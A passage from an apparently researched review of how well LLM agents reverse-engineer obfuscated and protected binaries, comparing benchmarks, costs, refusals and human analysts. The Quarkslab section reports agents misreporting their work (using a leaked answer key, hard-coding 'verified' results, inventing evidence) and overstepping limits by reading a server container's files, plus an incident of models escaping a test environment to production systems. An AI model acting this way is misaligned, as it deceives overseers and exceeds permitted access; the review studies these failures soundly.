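| Identify the file and its protections | 100% | 99% |
| Map the program's structure | 64% | 82% |
| Understand the relevant control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the central algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Name the algorithm | 44% | 21% |
| State the conditions a valid input must meet | 49% | 19% |
| Build a solver | 81% | 54% |
| Produce the correct flag | 100% | 0% |

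The failed runs examined the program's structure more often than the successful ones but were less likely to recognise what the code computed. They also repeated commands and restarted the analysis of the whole program, while the successful runs moved on to writing a solver. On picoCTF, the failed runs reached most of the analysis stages more often than the successful ones, probably because many of its puzzles have shortcuts.

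Half of the 852 failed runs ended because the budget ran out, and another quarter because the agent gave up. When the limit was raised from $3 to $5 per puzzle, Opus 4.7 solved only 14% of the puzzles it had failed, and GPT-5 solved 10%. Codex solved 10–15% of its failed puzzles when told to persist, and GPT-5 solved one of nine when allowed more planning rounds. Some of these runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change.

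Raising the reasoning effort setting, which makes a model think for longer, had mixed effects. Opus 4.7 fell from 51.7% at low effort to 44.8% at the highest, while Codex rose from 24.1% at its default setting to 34.5% at its highest.

Benkraouda and colleagues' conclusion that the agents lacked competence rather than resources is plausible for these models and these modest resource increases, but it doesn't hold generally. Spence and colleagues set no budget cap and found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 5.8% of binaries per attempt at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum effort.

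Reveree's results don't measure robustness because its puzzles did not come in matched clean and protected versions. Applying its stages to such pairs could show whether a protection stops an agent from reading the code or from understanding it.

### Memorised answers and small programs

An agent can also solve a public puzzle by remembering the solution. To test for this, Benkraouda and colleagues gave models the puzzle descriptions without the programs and asked for the flags. On picoCTF, Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the flags exactly and GPT-5 produced none, but each matched at least four consecutive characters in 25.9% of the flags. A four-character match may sometimes be a good guess, but an exact flag is hard to explain without memorisation. On NYU-CTF, no model produced an exact flag or partially matched more than 3.3% of the flags.

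A follow-up test reran the agent on puzzles that a model had already solved, with their names changed or their descriptions reworded. On picoCTF, success fell by at most five points. On NYU-CTF, renaming lowered success by 7.7 points for Opus 4.7, 18.8 for Codex and 30.0 for GPT-5. The agents still solved most of the puzzles, so they weren't relying on memory alone. The drops probably overstate the effect of the wording, because an agent can fail a puzzle it solved before even if nothing has changed.

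Memorisation can make an agent seem more or less robust than it is when its results on the original and protected versions of a program are compared. An agent that recognises the program in both versions looks robust without having analysed either. If the protection hides the strings the agent used to recognise the program, the agent can no longer rely on memory, and the drop in its score overstates how much the protection impaired its analysis.

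New programs avoid this problem, but they also have to be large enough to reveal differences between models. Spence and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on three file compressors without protections. Both models solved all eight builds of a new compressor with about 1,100 lines of code and all eight builds of a public one with about 200 modified lines. On a new, full-sized compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven builds and GPT-5.5 solved three.

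*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research that uses language models, found that data leakage, truncated context and ambiguity about which model was used each affected at least 20% of the papers it examined.

### Refusals, budgets and judges

A refusal doesn't show whether the agent could have analyzed the program. In the public tests by Spence and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of 262 binaries, mainly because it often refused on safety grounds. It fully solved 149, which is 82% of the graded binaries but 57% of the total. An analyst who needs an answer may care more about the 57%, while the 82% comes closer to measuring skill. However, the graded binaries aren't a fair sample, since they include no game or firmware binaries. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately for the clean and protected versions of the programs. If they drop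 the refused runs, the two sets may no longer contain the same programs.

Budget caps create a similar ambiguity. An agent that fails on a protected program after spending $3 might have succeeded with $5, in which case the protection only delayed it. Testing the protected and unprotected versions at several budgets would distinguish such delays from programs the agent can't solve at any affordable price. Reporting the cost of each success would also help, because a protection can make the analysis more expensive without changing the final score.

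Researchers often use a model as a judge when no rule can check the answer. In Reveree, the judge agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 decisions about understanding, and was stricter than the expert in six of the seven disagreements. The check covered only 15 runs, and the expert was one of the study's authors. Sava and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare malware reports with outside threat intelligence, although that model also wrote some of the reports. They treat the results as a proxy and note that only a study with human analysts could show whether the reports help.

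If the judge reads the agent's full record, it also reads any text that the sample's author planted in the file, and that text may mislead the judge as well as the agent.

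## How much do protections lower agents' success?

How much a protection lowers an agent's success or raises its cost depends heavily on the model, and models have improved quickly. In tests from spring 2025, every model failed on a single 15-line function protected with layered obfuscation. In autumn 2026, the strongest model was tested on programs about a thousand times as long. Protection barely lowered its success rate, but raised its cost by half.

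### Layered obfuscation on small programs

In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) gave eight commercial models the assembly code of a function that performs one of four short calculations, depending on its input. The researchers had obfuscated the function with control-flow flattening, instruction substitution (which replaces simple operations with longer equivalents) and bogus control flow (which adds branches that never run). The models worked from the text in a conversation, without an agent's tools, and the researchers graded how much help each model needed.

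Three models undid control-flow flattening without help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also removed bogus control flow unaided. No model reversed instruction substitution without help. Every model failed when all three techniques were combined, even with expert guidance. Claude's last attempt returned fixed numbers between 0 and 5, whereas the real function combines and multiplies its input.

The researchers call this shared failure a clear upper bound on what models could do at the time. They attribute the differences between models to four "dimensions": reasoning depth, pattern recognition, noise filtering and context integration. But they inferred these dimensions from the same results they use them to explain, and one function is too little to show whether the dimensions predict anything.

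A year later, *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents on somewhat larger puzzles, 432 in all, built from 48 encryption algorithms. Each program encrypts its input and compares the result with a stored value, and the agent has to find the input that matches. The compiler leaves the code unoptimised at the easiest of three difficulty levels and optimises it aggressively at the next. The hardest level also hides the constants that analysts use to recognise ciphers, which cut the number of algorithms a signature tool could identify from 20 to 1.

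Average scores fell at each step. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 64 out of 100 and found the input in 59% of the puzzles, counting the best of three attempts. A team of three human experts scored 92, with one attempt at each of 48 puzzles from the hardest level. GPT-5.4's average includes the easier levels, so the gap would probably have been wider on equal terms.

The agent software also affected the result. On the puzzles where GPT-5.4 did worst, it recovered 39.6% of the inputs with the researchers' own software and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex. Chen and colleagues didn't test professional obfuscators, partly because their output is often too long for a model's context window.

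Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes such a test from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was given IDA Pro and had to recover an eight-character password from a program of a few dozen lines, using static analysis only. The team produced 22 versions of the program with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. A second instance of Opus supervised the runs and could stop any that seemed stuck. Two runs hung for technical reasons, leaving 20.

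| Protection (Elastic, default settings) | Solved | Cost of each solution | Total spending | Spending per solution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| One technique | 4 of 6 | $0.47–6.00 | about $21 | about $5.30 |
| Two techniques | 3 of 6 | $1.08–3.85 | about $17 | about $5.80 |
| Heavy combinations | 0 of 7 | none | about $30 | no solution |

The success rate was 67% for single techniques and 50% for pairs. Elastic reports 50% and 38.5%, but these are shares of the eight successes.

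Some protections hindered the model much more than others. Mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions alone raised the cost of analysis by four cents over the unprotected program, while code virtualization raised it to $6.00. The model failed on every version that generates its machine code while running. A debugger might have revealed that code in memory, so the rule allowing only static analysis may have made these versions harder than they would be in practice.

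The score of 0 out of 7 doesn't show that the model can't solve the heavy combinations. The supervisor stopped ten of the twelve failed runs, some after they had spent only $2 or $3, although one successful run cost $6. Elastic suspects that Opus 4.6 could have solved more with a larger budget and some guidance. Its team also used Opus 4.6 to develop new obfuscation, which it reports worked about as well against the model as the hardest Tigress settings.

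### Full-sized programs with 44 protections

A password checker poorly represents the software that analysts examine at work. For SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging 16,900 lines, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The work took experts more than 5,000 hours. The programs are in C, C++, Rust and Go, and cover five domains: network protocols, file compressors, games, malware and firmware.

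Each binary comes with six tasks, which ordinary software grades. For a compressor, the agent receives six archives and must recover the original files byte for byte, although the binary contains no decompression code. For a game, it must trigger six hidden behaviours by submitting a list of moves, which the grader replays. During development, the researchers also had agents look for shortcuts. One found a hidden behaviour by searching the strings for its internal name, so the researchers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

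The protection suite has 44 methods in nine families:

- obfuscation and misleading strings;
- encryption of each memory page;
- decryption only when the program needs the code;
- debugger checks;
- tamper checks;
- online licensing;
- virtualization of the loader, which prepares the program to run;
- defences against memory dumps;
- defences against running the decryption code in another process.

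The researchers don't present the suite as unbreakable. Its stated goal is to raise the cost of analysis.

Eight presets combine the protection methods. Each of the 16 programs outside the firmware domain has eight unprotected builds, which cover every combination of optimisation, symbols and linking, and eight protected builds, one per preset. That gives 256 binaries, and six firmware binaries with their own protections bring the total to 262, with 1,572 tasks. All of a program's protected builds start from its optimised, stripped and statically linked version, so the matched comparison is between 128 protected binaries and only 16 unprotected ones.

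In the standardized setting, eight models used the same agent software at their highest reasoning effort, with the providers' safeguards on and limits of 500 steps and six hours. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of its graded binaries, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9% and Claude Opus 5 solved 12.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result until the researchers added GPT-6-Astra, and 31.5% is still the headline figure on the project page of Columbia University's DAPLab.

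These rates mix protected and unprotected programs. With the build held fixed, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 tasks out of six and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6-Astra's average fell by only 0.10, to 5.73. The other five models averaged 0.33 or lower with protection.

Fable's starting score of 5.33 needs correcting. It is too high to be an average over all 16 unprotected programs, because the model averaged only 0.19 on malware. At least one malware binary must be missing from the average because the run produced no gradable result. The omission doesn't explain the collapse in Fable's score. Even if all 35 points it earned on protected binaries came from the other three domains, its average on protected binaries in those domains would be below 0.5.

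Scores varied less across presets than across models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.19 on the simplest preset, which decrypts the whole program at the start, and 1.93 on each of two stricter presets that decrypt code on demand. Each average comes from 14 to 16 runs, so the order of the presets in between is uncertain.

### Malware and refusals

The malware programs are synthetic and safe to run. Each imitates six behaviours, including encrypting files for ransom and contacting a control server. The agent must write a tool that cleans up after all six. It earns a point for each behaviour only if the tool removes the malicious changes, leaves harmless data alone and prevents the behaviour from returning. If the tool alters anything that was there before the infection, the agent scores zero for the whole attempt.

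Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a leaderboard page that first appeared as *ReverseEngBench*, shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results for individual binaries. Together with the totals in the paper, they give these averages by domain:

| Domain (GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks out of six) | Unprotected, same build | Protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network protocols | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Compressors | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Games | 3.8 | 3.2 |
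| Malware | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Each unprotected average covers only four binaries, but the difference between games and malware is too large to dismiss. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on 27 of the 32 protected malware binaries, so the overall drop from 4.69 to 2.50 greatly understates how much protection hurt its malware analysis. Strict grading probably contributed to the zeros, because an agent earns nothing for understanding half of a behaviour. The model also had trouble with unprotected Go malware, scoring zero on six of the eight builds.

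Some malware failures came from misunderstanding the task. In a separate test of Claude Opus 5.5, Spence and colleagues added one sentence to the malware prompt explaining how the grader evaluates a cleanup. The model's single-attempt success rate on the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. Malware makes up about a quarter of the binaries, so if the other results stayed the same, the gain on malware was roughly 24 points. The same sentence added only 0.6 points for Claude Mythos 5.1.

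Refusals lowered GPT-6-Astra's success more than protection did. The model produced gradable results for 88 of the 128 protected binaries and 93 of the 128 unprotected ones, so protection itself seems to have triggered few refusals. The subject of the program mattered more. All 64 game binaries lack a gradable result, compared with only eight of the other protected binaries and three of the other unprotected ones.

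The absence of games also inflates GPT-6-Astra's average, because games were its weakest domain when the researchers tested it without safeguards. In that test, its single-attempt success rate was about 68% on games, compared with 88% on malware and more than 94% in each of the other domains.

Refusals were a minor problem in CREBench, where GPT-5.4 declined 9 of 1,041 attempts and no other model declined any. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that safeguards were too weak. GPT-6-Astra, the best model, has stronger safeguards, so it often gives no answer to an analyst with a suspicious file.

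### Symbols, optimisation and linking

SRE-Bench also measured the effect of stripping symbols, a build setting that legitimate developers use every day. Stripping lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50–71% compared with their scores on unprotected programs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10–15%, and GPT-6-Astra scored about 5.4 with or without symbols. Stripping takes a malware author no effort, so a team that uses a weaker model for triage should expect this loss on a large share of its samples.

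Optimisation and static linking, which copies library code into the binary alongside the author's own, are classic obstacles for human analysts, but they had little effect on the four strongest models. Optimisation lowered the weaker models' scores by 17–41%.

Optimisation had lowered models' scores in CREBench only a few months earlier. Better models probably account for much of the change, although GPT-5.5, which is newer than the best model in CREBench, is among the four in SRE-Bench whose scores optimisation still lowered. The two benchmarks use different programs and tools, so their results are only roughly comparable.

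DAPLab interprets the small effect of optimisation and linking as a sign that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what the code means. The scores alone don't support this, because an agent that was good at reading compiled code would produce the same result.

### Lost capability or higher cost?

In the standardized setting, Spence and colleagues divided each model's total spending by the points it earned, separately for protected and unprotected binaries. The calculation excludes firmware.

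| Model | Points on protected binaries (of 768) | Cost per point, unprotected | Cost per point, protected | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6-Astra | 504 | $2.15 | $3.18 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 303 | $6.52 | $22.39 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | $7.22 | $66.98 | 9.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 35 | $6.93 | $105.79 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | $11.02 | $138.54 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | $0.34 | $6.77 | 19.7 |
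| Grok 4.5 | 2 | $18.56 | $654.31 | 35.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | $79.51 | no points | none |

Grok 4.5's ratio of 35.3, the highest, is based on two points. A third point for the same money would have lowered it to about 24.

A higher cost per point can mean that the model spent more, that it earned less, or both. The paper's totals are enough for a rough separation:

- GPT-6-Astra earned about 500 points on each set of binaries, but its spending rose from about $8 to $13 per binary. Protection raised the price and took away almost no capability.
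- Fable 5.1 spent about $29 per binary on both sets, while its points fell from about 530 to 35. Its ratio of 15.3 reflects lost capability, at least in this setting.
- GPT-5.6 Sol suffered from both. It spent $53 per protected binary instead of $31, and earned half as many points.

Cost per fully solved binary is a more useful guide to which model to buy than cost per point. Across protected and unprotected binaries, the graded runs cost about $16 per fully solved binary for GPT-6-Astra, $129 for Fable 5.1 and $135 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost per point is misleading. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost less per protected point than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found only 10 points in 128 binaries, and nothing suggests that running it more often would find the rest.

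Elastic Security Labs also found that protection could raise the cost of solving a program without causing failure. The team applied the most aggressive Tigress settings to six protected programs that Opus 4.6 had already solved, and the model solved all six again. For the program that combined flattening with mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions, the cost rose from $1.47 to $6.60 and the time from 8 to 35 minutes. None of the other five cost more than 1.6 times its earlier amount, and the virtualized program became slightly cheaper to solve. The unprotected program also became about 20% cheaper on its second run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

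An extra $5 is trivial for a single important sample, but a company that processes thousands of files a day may decide against using an agent because of a fourfold increase in cost and time. Elastic draws the same distinction and concludes that obfuscation still works against automated pipelines, even when an agent given enough time can defeat it.

Vals AI reports that most of the expensive runs are on protected programs that the agent never solves, and concludes that spending more on a binary "does not buy points". But this comparison is between different binaries, and hard programs cost more whether or not the agent succeeds, so it doesn't show whether spending more on the same binary would help. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's most expensive runs fully solved the program, including a protected compressor for $122 and an unprotected one for $137.

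In a second set of tests, Spence and colleagues varied the models' effort level on the same binaries. GPT-6-Astra's single-attempt success rate rose from 52.3% at low effort to 88.0% at maximum effort, and Opus 5.5's rose from 53.1% to 82.1%. Using a better model helped more than raising the effort level. At medium effort, GPT-6-Astra solved 72.2% with an average of 34,000 output tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort solved 55.8% with 242,000.

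### The same protections without safeguards or budget limits

These higher-effort runs used the model providers' own systems and agent software, with safeguards off and no budget cap. The measure was also stricter, counting a binary as a success only if the model solved all six tasks. The table compares maximum-effort results on the 128 unprotected binaries with the average across the eight protection presets. It again leaves out firmware.

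| Model | One attempt, unprotected | One attempt, protected | Within four attempts, unprotected | Within four attempts, protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6-Astra | 88.7% | 86.7% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 78.1% | 100% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 63.9% | 47.7% | 82.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.5% | 46.9% | 78.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 51.8% | 64.8% | 57.0% |

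The unprotected columns include builds with symbols and without optimisation, which are easier for some models, so the differences probably overstate the effect of protection. Even so, no model's single-attempt success rate fell by more than 17 points. The stricter presets weren't consistently harder. Opus 5.5 did best, at 87.5%, on a preset designed to be among the hardest.

Protection seems to have barely affected Mythos 5.1, but its results suggest that low success in some domains helps explain this. It solved nearly all the protocol and compressor binaries, protected or not. It fully solved only about 5% of games and 8% of malware, so protection could not lower its success much in those two domains.

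OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes Mythos as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Yet Fable averaged 0.32 tasks out of six on protected binaries in the standardized setting, while Mythos completed all six on about half of them. Fable's apparent loss of capability must therefore have come largely from the test conditions. The limits on steps and time are probably not the main reason, since Fable's graded runs averaged 173 model calls and about two hours, well below those limits. The safeguards or the agent software may matter more, but Spence and colleagues changed the limits, safeguards and software together, so their results can't separate the causes.

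OpenAI's announcement lists scores from the two settings side by side, though they shouldn't be compared directly. Its table gives 88.0% for GPT-6-Astra, 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. The first two come from the tests without safeguards, but 12.5% matches Opus 5's score in the standardized setting, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.5%.

Most analysts can't use a model without its safeguards. At launch, OpenAI said it planned to loosen GPT-6-Astra's restrictions for malware analysis and other defensive work within weeks, through its Daybreak programme. Analysts without that access will probably get results closer to the standardized ones, including the refusals.

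## Why do agents fail, and do they fail as people do?

Nishizaka and colleagues studied the logs of three agents on 24 puzzles to find out what agents do wrong when they fail to get past a protection. They sorted protections into concealment, complication and misdirection.

The puzzles come from 15 hacking competitions held in 2025. Each is a small Linux program that checks an input, and the agent has to find the correct input or make the program print a secret text. In December 2025, the researchers gave the puzzles to Claude Code running Opus 4.5, to Codex CLI running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and to ChatGPT-5.2 Pro through its website. An agent had up to three attempts at each puzzle and needed to succeed only once. The two command-line agents worked through the set twice, once with a decompiler and once without.

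Claude Code solved 15 of the 24 puzzles (63%) with the decompiler and 17 (71%) without it. Codex CLI solved 14 (58%) either way. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, whose tools the researchers could not control, solved 19 (79%). Three puzzles were not solved by any agent. With so few puzzles, a 95% confidence interval around 63% runs from about 43% to 79%, so the scores are weak evidence of which agent is best.

### Four weaknesses

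The researchers describe an agent's work as a loop of observing, comprehending and planning. In the failed runs, they found four recurring weaknesses:

- *Training bias*: the agent assumes that unfamiliar code follows patterns common in its training data, such as a well-known cipher or the usual output of a compiler.
- *Over-trust in observations*: the agent accepts a tool's output, or its own earlier guess, as fact without testing it.
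- *Context limits*: the agent loses track of evidence that it collected earlier in a long run.
- *Plan persistence*: the agent sticks to a plan that keeps failing.

The published results contain 41 failures, counting each agent and each tool setting separately. Of these, 26 are labeled persistence, 16 context limits, 13 over-trust and 7 training bias. A failure can have more than one label.

Under concealment, the agents did worst on a puzzle called AVX-512, which is hard to debug with tools that run as ordinary programs. Every agent kept searching for a way to debug it without finding one, and the evaluators attributed all the failures to context limits. No team had solved the puzzle in the original competition either. In other cases, concealment mostly slowed the agents down. They copied the code of packed programs from memory after the programs had unpacked themselves, and they patched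 out a check that stopped a program from running under a debugger, as a human analyst would.

Complicating the code led the agents to choose the wrong tool. In the puzzle DOP, heavy changes to the control flow made the assembly hard to follow, so the agents often turned to symbolic execution. Some runs kept using it even after the number of possible paths exploded. Claude Code and Codex CLI failed with and without the decompiler. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved the puzzle, but took more than four hours.

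Complicated code didn't always stop the agents. Eight puzzles ran their checks in a custom instruction set, and at least one agent solved six of them by writing an emulator or disassembler for those instructions.

GATTA, the puzzle with the misleading cipher constants, is the example of misdirection. In several runs, agents concluded from the constants that the program used TEA or ChaCha20, then tested solutions for the wrong cipher. Nishizaka and colleagues report that agents given such cues tended to explain away evidence against their first idea. Both command-line agents failed this puzzle in both settings, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro needed 135 minutes.

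Two evaluators labelled the logs independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they labelled only the failures, so their labels don't measure how often successful runs had the same habits. Persistence is especially easy to label as a fault in hindsight, because the same behaviour looks like patience when the plan works. Benkraouda and colleagues did compare failures with successes, and found that failed runs mostly stall at comprehension and repeat commands. Their comparison doesn't establish whether the repetition causes the failure, since an agent may repeat commands because it hasn't understood the program and has nothing better to try.

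The puzzles are also small, none of them is malware, and the models are a year old. By autumn 2026, GPT-6-Astra was solving most of the much larger protected programs that Spence and colleagues built. The four weaknesses are a useful list of things to look for in a log, but their frequencies describe agents from December 2025.

### Doing without the decompiler

Removing the decompiler changed the outcome in only four cases. Claude Code solved two puzzles only without the decompiler, while Codex CLI solved one only without it and another only with it. With at most three attempts per puzzle, changes this small may be due to chance.

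According to the logs, the agents used a disassembler on all 24 puzzles and sometimes never opened the decompiler. When they did, they mostly used it to get an overview of the program or find where it used certain strings. They read the assembly for the central check, probably because obfuscated code often depends on details of registers and memory that a decompiler leaves out. One puzzle hid its control flow in C++ exception handlers, and the decompiler's output obscured those details. Claude Code failed that puzzle with the decompiler and solved it in 36 minutes without it.

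A program that confuses decompilers may therefore slow a human reader more than it slows a strong agent. The finding doesn't extend to weaker models, which benefit from decompiled code in the comparison with people described below.

### Running the code instead of understanding it

Dynamic analysis shows an agent the path a program took and the values and code that exist only while it runs. In April 2026, Radey and colleagues judged that models still had difficulty directing this work without a person. But in August 2026 Quarkslab, a security company that develops software protections, published a trial in which agents did a good deal of it unaided.

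Quarkslab gave Claude Code a series of increasingly protected programs and asked it to recover the hidden strings in each one and write a standalone script that performs the recovery. One program held three strings and another held six, each encrypted with its own key. Most sessions used Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5. The agent had 80 minutes and could not simply run the programs and read the output, because they were built for a different type of processor from the one in its machine.

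The agent worked in nearly the same way every time. It found the encrypted data and the routines that referred to it, rewrote those routines in Python, and ran them to get the strings. If rewriting looked too laborious, it ran the original code in an emulator or on a real device. "We never caught it defeating a protection," Quarkslab writes. The agent instead worked around all the protections, which included control-flow flattening, mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions, and conditions whose outcome is fixed but hard to see.

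This helps explain why early deobfuscation tests looked so bad for models. Tkachenko and colleagues asked models to work out the original function from obfuscated assembly, without tools. An agent that only needs a hidden string can run the obfuscated code without deobfuscating it. Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation still works, because no agent undid it. But recovering strings from protected code took about 45 minutes on average, so code can stay unreadable without keeping its strings secret.

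Running a fragment of malware shows what the fragment computes from certain inputs, but not whether or when the program calls it. An agent that uses this shortcut to decode a web address has found a good lead, but has not shown that the program contacts the address.

Running the whole program can answer that question, unless the program detects that it is being observed. If it then exits, the agent can no longer observe its behaviour but has a sign that something went wrong. Nishizaka and colleagues saw agents notice such a check and remove it. A program that changes its behaviour without any sign is more dangerous to an agent that trusts its observations. The record of the run is accurate, but it describes behaviour that the program would not show on a victim's computer, so the agent's report may leave out everything that matters.

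Agents can also get stuck in dynamic analysis. In the tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, agents working on the harder puzzles devoted a larger share of their effort to executing and debugging the program in failed runs than in successful ones. Radey and colleagues add that agents depend heavily on emulators, which reproduce some devices poorly. None of these studies ran the same agent with and without dynamic tools on the same programs, so how much the tools help is unknown. The best direct evidence is still the single Office document in the G DATA test.

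### Reports that don't match the work

In one of Quarkslab's sessions, someone had left in the agent's workspace an answer key that listed the hidden strings. The agent found the key and treated it as the truth for the rest of its analysis. It returned the correct strings and a fluent description of a decryption it had never carried out.

In a separate experiment, an agent tried to imitate an Android app that proves its identity to a server. It replayed recorded messages, but the server rejected them because they were valid only for a short time. The agent then noticed that the server was running in a container on the same machine, and read files from inside it instead of continuing with the app's code. When the researchers asked whether it had cheated, it said it had. Quarkslab compares this with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two models under evaluation broke out of their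 test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, having inferred that the benchmark's solutions were stored there.

An analyst's computer may contain earlier reports, notes from colleagues or access to other systems, though rarely an answer key. An agent looking for the easiest way to get an answer may use any of these and may not mention it in its report. In the Android case, the agent also acted on a system outside the sample, which was unsafe as well as poor analysis.

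Other sessions went wrong because the agent settled on a wrong explanation early. Some of the test programs contained checks for debuggers and emulators that read files, test permissions and raise signals, and Quarkslab had deliberately made these checks hard to follow. In several sessions, the agent described the program as characteristic of spyware or of malware controlled from a server. It kept this assumption in every later step and occasionally supported it with invented evidence. In another session, a file name contained "sh2", short for "string hider, version 2", but the agent took it to mean a Hitachi processor from the 1990s and looked for the matching instruction decoder.

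In triage, the spyware verdict would be a false alarm on protected commercial software, and the agent's reasons for it would sound convincing.

Some of the agent's scripts worked as described. Others gave the right answer but misdescribed how the agent had found it. The agent presented one of these as an emulator, but the script only printed the hidden text. The log showed that the agent had done real analysis. It had extracted the data tables, rewritten the decoding formula and noticed that one of the formula's inputs did not affect the result, but it put none of this into the script. When the researchers objected, the agent tried to write an honest version and could not get it to work.

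The remaining scripts were not based on adequate analysis. If decoding failed, one script returned a hard-coded sentence as a "verified" result. Sometimes the answer came from an earlier session on a similar program that happened to contain the same string.

Running such a script is not enough to expose it, because it prints the correct string. The report's tone doesn't help either, since Quarkslab found that the agent sounded as confident when it had made something up as when it was right.

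Quarkslab calls the trial exploratory and doesn't report how many sessions it ran or how many had each outcome. The trial used one agent product, and Quarkslab has a commercial interest in showing that protections still matter. The examples show that strong models sometimes write false accounts of their own work, but not how often they do.

### People and agents on the same two programs

Quarkslab says that a stuck agent may produce a confident report, whereas a person would admit to being stuck and explain why. Its trial included no people, but two linked studies had people and models analyze the same programs.

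The human data come from *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study by Basque, Doria and colleagues presented in February 2026. Half of its 48 participants described themselves as novices and half as experts. Each analyzed two programs of about 430 and 460 lines. One was a server with its own communication protocol, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Both had a weakness that would let an outsider read a protected file. The participants had IDA Pro but no debugger, and the programs were not obfuscated. Each participant could also ask a language model for help on one of the two programs, chosen at random. The researchers scored the participants' written explanations.

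In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same programs to nine models working alone in IDA Pro, five times each. Another model, GPT-5.1, marked the explanations against seven facts an analyst should have recovered. It agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of the 200 decisions checked. The researchers compared the agents with the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program.

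| Average score out of seven (Doria and colleagues) | Server | File manager |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
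| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

For GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, the results ruled out a deficit of more than one point against the top ten people on either program. These agents took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager.

The three human groups add up to all 48 participants, so some of the top ten may have had a model's help, which would raise the human standard. Some of the models may also have had an advantage, because the programs and their source code were public before those models finished training. Both programs were small and had no protections, so the results don't show how people or models would cope with the techniques in the earlier sections.

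### Different routes through the code

People and agents looked at about the same share of each program but moved through it differently. People usually went from a function to one that calls it or that it calls, and they often returned to functions they had already viewed. On the server, return visits made up 86% of people's function views but only 8% of those by the three strongest agents. Jumps between functions with no direct connection made up 82% of these agents' moves, compared with 7% of people's. The same differences appeared on the file manager but were smaller. Doria and colleagues call the agents' pattern "greedy fetching".

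Greedy fetching makes sense for an agent because a function it has read stays in its context. People forget, so they return to the code, rename functions and write comments. In the best agent runs, the agents renamed nothing and wrote no comments, although their tools allowed both. Basque and colleagues found that participants who added more names, types and comments by hand tended to understand the program better, but found no such association when a model added them. Choosing a name may force an analyst to decide what a function does, though people who already understand a program will also find it easier to name things.

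The agents' habit works only as long as the code fits into the context. On these two programs, every model used less than 15% of its context window on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the low scores. But when Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs, even a window of a million tokens was too small for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications. Disassembly takes about twice as much space as decompiled code. The sample also excludes packed programs, and obfuscation often makes code longer, so the problem is probably worse for protected malware. Nishizaka and colleagues' command-line agents had windows of only 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, which may be one reason context limits came up so often in their logs.

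An agent that rarely goes back could also be more likely to keep an early mistake. That would fit the over-trust that Nishizaka and colleagues describe. But the two programs contained no decoys, and the agents that rarely went back did as well as the best people. Whether the habit makes agents easier to mislead is still untested.

The habit also depends on what the agent reads. In a further experiment, the decompiler tool returned the original source code, with names and types. The three strongest agents then read 65% of the server's functions instead of 89%, and 33% of the file manager's instead of 73%, but understood the programs just as well. Strong agents seem to need less reading when the code is clearer. Weaker models can fail to find the answer without names, as Spence and colleagues found when they stripped the symbols.

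Weaker models also had trouble with the tools. When Doria and colleagues put the whole decompiled program into the prompt, so that the model no longer had to request functions one at a time, the six open-weight models scored an average of 2.7 points higher on the server. Gemma 4 31B rose from 3.2 to 6.8, level with the best people. The three closed models showed no significant gain. Gemma had mainly failed to collect the code in its original runs, though a log of them might have suggested that it could not understand the program. Giving the open-weight models the full disassembly did not reliably improve their scores, so a decompiler is worth having for them.

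### Familiar patterns, and findings that aren't there

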